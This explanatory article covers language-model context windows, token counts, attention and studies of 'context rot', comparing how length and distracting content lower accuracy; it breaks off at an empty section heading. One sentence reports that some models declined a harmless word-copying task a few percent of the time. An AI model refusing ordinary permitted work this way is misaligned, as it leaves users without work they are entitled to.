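# How long context windows affect language model behaviour and focus

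## What is a context window, and what fills it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads the text so far, computes which words are likely to come next, adds one and repeats the process. It draws only on what it learned in training and on its context: the operator's instructions, the user's question, attached documents, the earlier conversation, and the results of any searches or other tools. The context window is the largest amount of context the model can take in at once. In 2022 a window might hold three pages, while by late 2026 the leading models accept about seven novels' worth. It is easy to find out whether a text fits in the window but harder to find out how the model behaves once the text is there, and people who use these systems every day disagree about it.

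### Tokens and window sizes

Developers measure context in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token can be a single character or a short word such as "cat", and software splits longer words into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, in the Gemini documentation, puts a token at about four characters and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. A fair rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token. Developers split text differently, so a million tokens is not exactly the same amount of text at every company.

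Pictures and sound become tokens too. Google counts 258 tokens for a small image, 32 for each second of audio and, at the standard rate, 263 for each second of video. A token count can be a poor guide to how much content an input has. An hour of recorded talk takes up about 115,000 tokens as audio, but a transcript at 150 words a minute would need only about 12,000.

Context windows grew very fast and then more or less stopped growing. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's document assistant NotebookLM, said his team could fit about 1,500 words into the window in the summer of 2022 and 1.5 million by November 2024 (quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog). Most of that increase came with one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in early 2024.

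Current models have context windows close in size to Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1 million tokens for all four of its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for each of its newest two, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. In the Gemini 4 family, Google gives 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Argon. Google added Carbon and Neon to that family in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (2026) calls Carbon Google's strongest model, while Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, offers the cheaper Neon for complex coding and analysis.

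| Model | Date | Context window, in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | December 2023 | 200,000 | Willison |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | before March 2024 | 30,720 (input) | Willison |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | March 2024 | 1,048,576 (input) | Willison |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,047,576 (input) | Willison |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | from 200,000 to 1 million | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Argon | late 2026 | 1,048,576 | Google |
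| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 1 million | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | late 2026 | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |

Meta advertised a larger window, of 10 million tokens, for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, but none of the three developers above has matched it. Access to million-token windows did widen after 2024. Anthropic at first offered Claude Sonnet 4's million-token window only to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit, and it charged double for input beyond 200,000 tokens. Willison noted that by March 2026 the company had dropped the surcharge on its newer models.

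The window also has to hold what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of an earlier model in the same series, gives limits of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output, which add up to the full 1,050,000. Gemini 4 Argon has a single pool for the input, the answer and the "thinking", the working-out that a model writes before it answers. If a user puts in a million tokens, 48,576 are left for the thinking and the answer.

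### Why a conversation keeps growing

A chat model does not remember previous turns, so each time the user sends a message, the software sends the model the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. Google therefore tells developers to find the size of the next turn by adding the new message to the history and counting everything together.

The totals grow faster than most users would guess. Suppose every message is 100 tokens long and every reply is 400. The twentieth request then contains nineteen full exchanges plus the new message, or 9,600 tokens. Over the twenty turns, the model processes 97,000 tokens, of which the user typed 2,000. Developers reduce the cost and the waiting time by caching, which means storing the results of earlier reading so that the computer need not repeat it, but this does not shorten the context. OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens of ordinary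 input for its most capable model and 40 cents per million for cached input.

Whatever enters a conversation tends to stay in it. A wrong guess in the third turn is still there in the thirtieth, along with the user's correction and the model's apology. It goes away only if someone starts a new conversation or the software shortens the history, for instance by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The visible conversation is only part of the context. Pages of operator instructions, tool descriptions and saved notes about the user may precede a one-line question without appearing on the screen.

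### How a model uses the text it is given

Attention connects one part of the context with another. When the model computes the next token, it compares its current position with the earlier tokens, gives each a weight, and blends their information in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to a fixed total, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The model repeats this process many times in parallel within each of its layers, and it learns how to assign the weights during training.

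A lease might define "the Tenant" as Harlow Bakery on page 2 and, on page 90, require the Tenant to repair the roof. If a user asks who has to fix the roof, the model can answer "Harlow Bakery" only by giving weight to both the clause and the definition, and very little to the 87 pages in between. This weighting is difficult because those pages also repeatedly mention tenants, roofs and repairs. Distance alone is not a barrier, since in the standard design attention reaches page 2 as directly as it reaches the previous line.

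Attention can also weigh only what is present. In *AbsenceBench*, a test by Harvey Yiyun Fu and colleagues that Willison described in June 2025, models received a document and a copy with some lines removed, and had to identify what was missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.4 on sequences of numbers and 87.3 on poems, but 30.9 on changes to computer code. Fu and colleagues suggest, as a first hypothesis, that models struggle with this task because a gap gives them nothing to attend to. That does not by itself explain why gaps in poems should be so much easier to identify than gaps in code.

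In-context learning is the other thing to know about. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers that training fixed in it (the word is the same as for attention, the thing is different). Here is a prompt of four lines:

> The parcel came crushed: blue
> Works exactly as I hoped: green
> It stopped charging after a week: blue
> My daughter loves it:

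A capable model will continue with "green". It has to infer from the three finished lines that blue stands for complaints and green for praise, because the prompt contains no explanation of the code and the code exists nowhere else. Without those lines, nothing would lead the model to write a colour.

A larger window has room for more examples. Google Cloud's *Long context* credits Gemini's long window with making the models much better at in-context learning, but Google sells Gemini, and having room for more examples does not guarantee that a model uses them well. In-context learning also picks up patterns that nobody intended as examples, such as twenty curt messages from a user or twenty failed attempts at the same repair.

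### Where the length comes from

A context of 200,000 tokens can come about in several ways, and the resulting texts have little in common besides their size.

Sometimes the source material is itself long. In April 2025 Willison gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete code of a program he maintains and every comment in a discussion of how to restructure it, 202,680 tokens in all, and asked for an implementation. The model used 1,859 tokens for thinking and then wrote a reply of 10,460 tokens. Willison thought the result was shockingly good, partly because it included points he had missed, such as the need to convert old database records. This is only one success, reported by an expert who knew the code well enough to judge the answer. It is still a clear example of a long-input task, because the user chose all of the material for the task.

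A user history is different because its author wrote it for other purposes. If an assistant needs to draft emails in someone's style, the software might put forty of that person's old emails into the context. At 250 words each, they total 10,000 words, or between 12,500 and 16,700 tokens by Google's ratio. Many products instead use stored memory, which consists of short notes about the user that the software saves and inserts into later conversations. Fifty notes of fifteen words each would take up only 940 to 1,250 tokens. The raw emails preserve the person's rhythm and vocabulary, but they also include irrelevant details, such as dentist appointments and delivery times. The notes are more compact, but they contain only what a person or program has already judged worth keeping.

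The third source is the model's own work. An agent is a model in a loop. It repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, and each round adds to the record. If a coding agent writes 300 tokens at every step and gets back 2,000 tokens of file contents or error messages, the record reaches 230,000 tokens after a hundred steps and fills a million-token window at about step 435. Some real tasks run longer than that. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Fable 5 that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks" and improves its results by using its own notes. No Claude model takes in more than a million tokens at once, so a task of that length cannot fit in the context window, and the model must rely partly on its notes or on something else that carries the work from one stretch to the next.

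An agent's record is also the least tidy of these texts, because nobody selected what went into it. It contains abandoned plans, files that have since changed and the model's own mistakes, and it gets longer when the task is going badly. An agent that fails after 300,000 tokens may have failed because the context was long, because it was full of errors, because the task took 130 dependent steps, or because the task was too hard for the agent regardless. These possible causes cannot be separated in everyday use because they nearly always occur together. A coding assistant's context may well contain a long input, notes about its user and a growing record at the same time.

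### Focus and "context rot"

When context windows were small, developers trimmed and filtered text to save tokens. Google Cloud now recommends starting by putting everything into the context. But Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding tool aider, advised against large contexts in January 2025, in remarks that Willison reproduced. In his experience, every model stopped following its standing instructions beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and could no longer find or copy pieces of code correctly. He said a very large context might still suit tasks with a lot of "low value" text.

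Comparing such reports requires a definition of "focus" that an observer can check from the output alone. A model keeps its focus when it uses the relevant text, ignores the rest, follows its instructions and finishes the task. For example, a landlord might supply forty leases and ask for a table of notice periods, with no commentary. The model uses the relevant text if it gives the right periods, and ignores the rest if it doesn't copy a period from an outdated draft among the leases. Adding a paragraph of legal advice would break the instructions, and stopping after twelve rows would leave the task unfinished. A model can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others, which is one reason two people can watch the same model and disagree about whether it lost focus.

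A model can appear to lose focus when the software running it has cut off part of the input. In January 2025 Willison fed about 63,000 tokens of code to a small Qwen model with an advertised window of a million tokens, and the model seemed to describe only the last file. The program running it had a default limit of 2,048 tokens and had discarded the rest before the model received it.

A model can also receive a text in full and still fail to use it. Claude 2.1, released in 2023, could take in 200,000 tokens, but it often failed to answer a question that depended on one sentence buried in them. Anthropic raised the score on its own test from 27% to 98% by beginning the model's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context". The figures are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can accept much more text than it reliably uses.

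This sort of decline got its popular name in June 2025, when Workaccount2, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, complained that models "poison their own context" and proposed calling the effect context rot. Willison recorded the comment on 18 June and credited Workaccount2 with coining the phrase. Workaccount2 claimed that quality falls off rapidly as a context grows, especially if it fills up with distractions and dead ends, and that even a good context starts to go bad at around 100,000 tokens, at least with Gemini 2.5. Workaccount2 attributed the decline to content in the first claim and to length in the second, with only a heavy user's experience as evidence for either. A month later, Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI software, used the phrase as the title of a report on experiments with inputs of increasing length, and after that it became common. It now usually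 means any decline in a model's reliability as its context grows, whatever the cause.

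## Does extra text do harm by its length or by its content?

Since 2023, researchers have separately tested the two causes of context rot that Workaccount2 named, length and content, using prompts that vary one and keep the other fixed. Both do harm, and how much depends mostly on the model and on whether the extra text contains anything that could be mistaken for the answer.

### The needle test and its shortcut

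For several years, the needle-in-a-haystack test was the standard check on a large context window. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long run of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only this sentence answers. Greg Kamradt, who popularised the test in 2023, used essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. Repeating the test at many lengths and positions shows whether a model can retrieve information from every part of its window. Leading models have long scored close to 100%.

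That score shows little, because the question usually shares words with the needle. In one later version, the question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle contains the words "best writing tip I received from my college classmate". A model can find that sentence by matching words, as a keyword search would. Real questions seldom share so many words with the text that answers them. For example, a tenant who asks about leaving early may need a clause in which the only relevant word is "termination".

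In *NOLIMA* (short for "no literal matching"), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle. One of their questions is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum." The model has to link the museum to Helsinki, where it is located, and pick out the relevant sentence from pages of text from books. GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, scored 99.3% in short contexts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models had lost more than half of their short-context score by that length.

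When Modarressi and colleagues restored the shared words between the question and the needle, models did much better at the same lengths. When the question's words appeared in an irrelevant sentence instead, models did worse than they had with no shared words. Many models seem to rely on word matching in long texts, and it can mislead them as easily as it can help them.

The gap persists in small models that researchers still use. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two of them on NoLiMa and on a test of ordinary questions about a set of documents. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the ordinary questions and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% to 75.4% on the ordinary questions and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. With the same added length, both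 models lost about a ninth of their score on the ordinary questions and more than half on NoLiMa.

### Keeping the task fixed

Scores can fall on longer prompts because the task gets harder, so a drop does not prove that length itself is the cause. In Graphwalks, an OpenAI test, the model traces connections through a network, and a longer prompt means a bigger network to search, so a person would also do worse on the longer version.

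The cleaner design keeps the question and the evidence identical and changes only the padding. If a model answers correctly with 300 tokens of input but wrongly with 30,000, a harder question cannot be the cause. The padding must not contradict the evidence, and the tester must first confirm that the model can do the task without padding.

*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) was an early test of this kind. Five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, answered true-or-false questions that depended on two facts. For example, they were told that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie, and had to decide whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Each fact opened a short paragraph, and the whole prompt was about 250 tokens long. When padding brought the prompts to 3,000 tokens, average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Guessing would score 0.5,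 so the models lost more than half of their advantage over chance.

Levy and colleagues also padded prompts by repeating the two key paragraphs, so the prompts contained nothing irrelevant and the evidence appeared throughout. They expected no decline, but accuracy still slipped. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the drop was smaller than with irrelevant text. In the models of early 2024, some of the harm came with length even when every added word was relevant.

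### Chroma's report

*Context Rot*, a July 2025 Chroma report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, applied this design to 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The needle experiments alone took 194,480 requests, with eight lengths and eleven needle positions for every combination of needle and haystack. Chroma published the accuracy scores as charts, which show the direction of an effect more clearly than its size. Chroma sells search databases, so it stood to gain from the finding that models handle unselected text badly, but it released its code so others can check the work.

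Hong and colleagues first tested how the similarity between question and evidence affects accuracy. NoLiMa had not isolated this effect, since 72.4% of its question-needle pairs also need outside knowledge, such as the location of a museum. Hong and colleagues instead wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured how close each needle was to its question in meaning. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the needles ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for a question about writing advice and from 0.521 to 0.829 for one about search software. As the padding grew, accuracy fell faster for the least similar needles than for the close matches. Weak similarity alone does not explain this drop, since the better models could answer even from the least similar needles in short contexts.

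The distractor experiment used an easy needle, the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and added four near-misses. These were advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, a tip from a high school classmate, and a tip the speaker no longer believed in. A single near-miss lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. The same near-misses did more harm in longer prompts, so the effects of length and content were not simply additive in this experiment.

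The GPT models were the most likely to fail by giving a confident wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied instead that the text contained no answer, a failure that a user would have noticed sooner.

A needle was sometimes, but not always, harder to find among text on its own subject. Among Graham's essays, models found needles about search software (average similarity to the essays 0.368) more easily than needles about writing (0.529). Among scientific papers, the difference in similarity was larger (0.394 against 0.654), but it hardly affected the scores.

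All 18 models did better when Hong and colleagues shuffled the haystack's sentences, although an out-of-place sentence ought to be easier to spot in a coherent essay. Shuffling leaves the length, the subject and nearly all the words unchanged, so something about connected prose must have made the search harder. Hong and colleagues could not explain the result.

The next test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's earlier conversations with an assistant. For 306 questions, each model received either the full chat history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, at about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Letting models think before they answered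 raised scores with both versions but did not close the gap.

This experiment is the closest to everyday use, but it is the least informative about the effect of length. The full histories were longer, but they also contained near-misses, and the model had to search them for evidence that the short version supplied directly.

Finally, the models had to copy a row of 25 to 10,000 words that were all identical except one, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". Seven word pairs with 1,090 variations each made 7,630 prompts per model. In every model family, the copies got worse as the row got longer. Most of the Gemini models began to insert stray text at around 500 to 750 words, and Qwen3-8B, in the middle of a 5,000-word row of "golden", wrote that it needed to "chill out" and might go to the beach. Some models occasionally declined the task, and the scores leave those cases out. Claude Opus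 4 declined 2.89% of the time, GPT-4.1 2.55% and Qwen3-8B 4.21%.

The copying test does not measure the effect of input length alone, even though it has no near-misses and nothing to look up. The output grows with the input, and a model that loses its place once may never find it again. Even if the chance of losing its place were the same at every word, it would copy a row of 10,000 words less accurately than a row of 25.

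### Blank and masked padding

All the padding described so far contained words, which might distract a model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out that possibility. They used four types of short problem: adding up three numbers from a list of fifty, school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and short pieces of programming. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and padding in between. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question exactly, to check whether the models could find them.

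Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 97% of the exam problems without error, both with no padding and with 30,000 tokens of Graham's essays as padding. But its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% without the padding to 39.0% with it (guessing would score 25%).

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces. In another version they moved the blanks to the front, so the evidence came directly before the question. In the strictest version they masked the padding, so attention gave it no weight. The model then worked from the evidence and the question alone, as in the short prompt, except that the two were 30,000 positions apart. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Llama lost in each case.

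| Task | Essays between | Blanks between | Blanks in front | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| School mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Exam questions | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Comparing the first two columns gives a rough split between length and content. Between 56% and 83% of Llama's loss remained when the padding contained nothing to read. For Mistral 7B, the other small model, the share ranged from 32% on programming to 88% on school mathematics. Content clearly added to the loss, but for these two models it often accounted for less of it than length did.

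In one example of a failure with blanks, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly restated all of this, including that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

There are reasons to be cautious about this split between length and content. Prompts with 30,000 spaces or 30,000 masked positions in the middle are very unusual, so the harm may come more from their strangeness than from length itself. Models did worse with masked text than with blanks in some cases, which is hard to explain if masking only removes distraction. A model that can recite a passage on request may also fail to use it unprompted while solving a problem. Finally, Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

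The bigger commercial models of the time held up far better. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost an average of 2.8 points across the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost nothing on average, because a gain in school mathematics made up for small losses elsewhere. However, a Claude Sonnet model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions, well below guessing, so it had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's title well for two small models from 2023 and 2024, but much less well for the large ones.

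### Distractors at equal length

Extra text can do harm through its content even when it adds little length. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems sharply reduced accuracy, even though the problems were still only a few lines long.

Levy and colleagues held the length constant and compared padding made of passages from other questions in their dataset with padding made of extracts from books. The book extracts mostly did more harm, although the researchers had expected the opposite because the passages closely resembled the evidence. The passages never mentioned the people in the question, so none of them could offer a competing answer. Along with Chroma's mixed results on subject matter, this suggests that resemblance alone does not make a text harmful.

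Extra passages can do more harm when they seem relevant to the question. *UNREAL* (2026), which proposes a single model for both searching and reading, includes an experiment on NoLiMa in which the right passage was always present and the extra passages were either random or picked by a search as relevant to the question. The picked passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference widened as the number grew. This is a problem for anyone who builds an assistant on top of a search engine, since a good search engine returns near-misses by design.

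The sharpest contrast comes from *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), which covers five small open models with between half a billion and three billion weights. Each prompt contained a list of labels with values, and the model had to return the value for one label. The prompts ran from 512 to 32,000 tokens. With neutral padding, four of the five models were at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and one of them stayed there all the way to 32,000. A single statement that gave the same label a different value multiplied the models' loss by between 9 and 110. (Loss is a penalty that rises as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.)

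Reasonable doubt may explain part of those large increases in loss. Suppose a model is 99% sure of the right value and then meets a second statement that contradicts the first. If it then gives each value a 50% chance, its loss rises about 69-fold. A careful human would hesitate too, unless the prompt made clear which statement to trust.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* also compares two predictors of the loss over 126,473 trials. The share of attention that went to the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. This is good evidence that length mattered little in this task, but weaker evidence about attention. Attention helps produce the model's answer, so it would predict the answer well no matter what had disturbed it.

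A difference in tasks is the most likely reason these results seem to conflict with those of Du and colleagues, whose small models did badly with padding that contained no rival. Reading a value off a list is the easiest kind of needle test, with exact word matching, and neutral padding does little harm there. Du and colleagues' exam and programming questions required the model to work something out from what it had read. Chroma's results support this explanation, since the same padding did more harm when the question matched the evidence less closely.

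Padding can also give the model extra work. Hong and colleagues cite Latent List, a Google DeepMind test in which a model tracks a fixed number of changes to a list in a computer program. Padding the program with commands that cancelled each other out lowered scores more than padding it with print commands. Neither kind of padding changed the correct answer, but the cancelling commands looked as if they mattered.

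Pure gibberish also harms performance, though by very different amounts in different models. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents a harmless task that required using several software tools in the right order, and placed random tokens after the task description. With 200,000 random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero, while DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only 10 points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest window of the three, at 2 million tokens. The researchers also compared types and positions of padding, but they used harmful requests, where refusing lowers a model's score too, so that comparison can't be used to measure focus.

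### Repeats on newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested above. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are generations behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Several experiments from 2026 repeat parts of the earlier work on models up to GPT-5.5, with noticeably better results.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts among thousands of unrelated one-sentence facts and asked a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed between 93% and 100% up to 700,000 characters. On a similar two-fact task, the models Levy tested had lost about a quarter of their accuracy at 3,000 tokens.

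The unrelated facts shared little wording with the evidence, which made the evidence easy to pick out. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also used a version of NoLiMa that placed two relevant sentences in the text of a book, and asked the models to cite the lines they relied on. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 cited the two sentences 95.1% and 98.6% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 cited them 64.6% and 21.4% of the time. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a model can answer correctly without citing everything, but they show that a test that has become easy for one leading model may still be hard for another.

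The best evidence at greater lengths comes from a side experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). Models solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids, in prompts padded with other puzzles without their solutions. When the context grew from about 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's score fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither fall was statistically significant over ten runs. However, this comparison would not show any harm that sets in before 99,000 tokens, and most earlier studies found harm well below that length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that in tasks with many dependent steps, padding lowered success from the start but did not make it fall faster as the number of steps grew.

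Language models still have trouble copying text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) covers strings made up of two different symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000, and lists of up to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew. Accuracy also fell when strings of the same length were more repetitive. Chroma's rows of "apple" may have been harder to copy than they looked, because they contain few distinct points that a model can use to keep its place.

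The clearest loss in newer models appears on hard problems. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of 400 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The prompt labelled the plays as "old data" and marked where they ended, so nothing in it suggested that they mattered. All five models lost accuracy and reasoned less before answering.

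| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Thinking tokens, alone | Thinking tokens with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |

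With 400 problems, a difference of two or three points could be due to chance, so Gemini's accuracy may not have fallen at all. On a set of difficult science questions, Gemini scored 89.6% with and without the plays, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. In closer tests on two of the models, most of the loss was on medium and hard problems, with little on easy ones. This fits the lookup tests, in which neutral padding barely affected the stronger models.

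Distraction in the usual sense does not seem to be the cause. Rodionov and colleagues read one model's thinking and found only passing remarks that the play was irrelevant. For two of the models, they also replaced Shakespeare with lemmas, short mathematical results with their proofs. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with the lemmas and 67.8% with the plays, and gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% and 64.0%. Adding either kind of padding lowered scores by six to ten points, but the choice between them made a difference of at most half a point.

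"Length" may be slightly the wrong word, because a large part of the effect appears as soon as the prompt contains anything besides the problem. On easier problems, a few hundred tokens of padding shortened Qwen's thinking by 18%, and much longer padding cut it by half.

Neither the plays nor the lemmas contained a wrong answer to the problem, and wrong answers did the most harm per word in the older and smaller models. If that also holds for current models, the landlord with forty leases can add a hundred pages of unrelated letters and expect accuracy to fall by a few points on the hardest questions. Adding one superseded draft with a different notice period would probably do more harm, though it is only a page or two long.

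## Which kinds of task suffer from longer input, and which gain?

The landlord with forty leases can make very different requests about the same input. Finding Harlow Bakery's notice period requires one sentence from one lease. If the pile holds three drafts of that lease, the model also has to tell near-identical passages apart. Working out which tenants could leave before the roof repairs start requires combining clauses from several documents, and counting the leases with less than three months' notice requires reading all forty and keeping a tally. Longer input hurts the count far more than the simple lookup, and it helps with a few kinds of request.

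In 2024, Yen, Gao and colleagues tested models with HELMET, a collection of tasks that includes answering questions about long documents, summarising and learning from many examples. They found that a model's score on one kind of task poorly predicted its score on another, and that needle tests did not reliably predict performance on practical work.

### Finding one fact

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues released RULER in 2024 as a harder version of the needle test. Eight of its thirteen tasks are needle searches. In a typical item, the sentence "The special magic number for XXX is 12345" is placed among Paul Graham's essays, and the model has to give the number. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, an essay from autumn 2025, notes that the magic number stands out from the text around it. In the other five tasks, the model follows a chain of variables, picks out the most common words in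 a long list, or answers questions that draw on several passages.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, gave all thirteen tasks to two fairly recent models at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol returned 65.5% of the required answers and Claude Opus 4.5 returned 62.5%. The Opus 4.5 score doesn't measure focus, because both lengths exceed the model's limit of 200,000 tokens. Both fit within GPT-5.6 Sol's limit, but its average doesn't show which tasks it did badly on, since a model that found every needle and failed everything else would score 62%.

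On a plain needle test, with documents of 16,000 to about 500,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% and Opus 4.5 scored 60%. Context window overflow probably explains much of Opus's result. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is surprisingly low, since leading models usually pass this test, and may be due to how the prompts were delivered. When Belcak and colleagues let the models search the documents and read only the matches, both scored 100%. Longer input can at best leave accuracy unchanged on this task, because the rest of the text contributes nothing to the answer.

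### Telling lookalikes apart

In OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the prompt is a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical. At the end, the model might have to repeat the second poem about tapirs. GPT-4o wrote all the pieces, so the model can't rely on style to tell the tapir poems apart, only on their order. The test has versions with two, four and eight matching pieces, and it gets harder as that number rises.

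By autumn 2025, several models scored above 95% on MRCR at 8,000 tokens, according to *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*. MRCR is a generous measure because it gives partial credit for replies that nearly match the original. The essay also introduces a similar test, in which the model uses a paraphrase to find a sentence and then copies the sentence next to it. Even the best models lost about 6% on this test when only exact copies counted.

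Asking a model to find the second of several poems about tapirs is an artificial task, but a landlord with three drafts of one lease needs much the same skill, which is telling near-copies apart. Larger archives usually contain more near-copies, so people blame length for errors that the near-copies cause.

### Joining several facts

Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 was almost always right up to about 200,000 tokens when the input contained two plain facts among thousands of unrelated ones. BABILong is a harder test that hides short statements in the text of books, for example that Mary picked up the apple, that she went to the kitchen and, much later, that she went to the garden. To work out where the apple is now, a model has to use all the relevant statements and their order. Other items involve counting or negation.

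Belcak and colleagues used 550 BABILong questions with texts of five lengths, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70.7% correctly with the whole text in its context and 94.0% when it searched the text and read only small parts. It wrote about the same amount in both cases, so extra reasoning does not explain the gap. With the whole text in context, it missed about a quarter of the questions it was able to answer.

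GraphWalks, a network test from OpenAI, is a good way to compare two tasks at the same input length. The prompt is a long list of links between nodes. In the "parents" version, the model names every node that links directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search version, it starts at one node and follows links outward, so each step depends on the one before. The F1 score drops when the model leaves out a correct node or adds a wrong one.

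In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access version of Claude Fable 5, on both. The website Agentpedia quotes the results:

| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | not given |

The fall from 91.1 to 79.4 may be partly due to the bigger network. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions at a million tokens, because their prompts are equally long and contain the same kind of list. Mythos 5 still scored 18 points lower when it had to follow links step by step. Anthropic averaged five runs at the model's highest effort setting, so bad luck in a single run is an unlikely explanation.

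AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses real documents, which are messier than lists of links. It has 100 questions about sets of reports, legal texts and academic papers, and the sets average about 100,000 tokens. In one question, the model receives four documents and has to rank industries by their consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The key passage reports 12 notices for airlines and 4 for accommodation, then mentions a broadcaster with 10 contraventions, which a model could wrongly include in the ranking.

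GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82% on AA-LCR with the full documents and 83% when it searched them and read only extracts. Opus 4.5 scored 65% with the full documents and 84% when it searched. An average set of documents fills only half of Opus 4.5's context window, so overflow can't explain much of its 19-point gap. Differences in thinking time might, since Opus 4.5 wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question with the full documents and about 3,000 when it searched. For GPT-5.6 Sol, having everything in the context caused no loss in accuracy that 100 questions could detect.

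Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gives the model a score of 61 on an index that combines AA-LCR with eight other tests. Most of those eight have little to do with long documents, so the combined score doesn't show how the model handles such documents.

### Counting over the whole text

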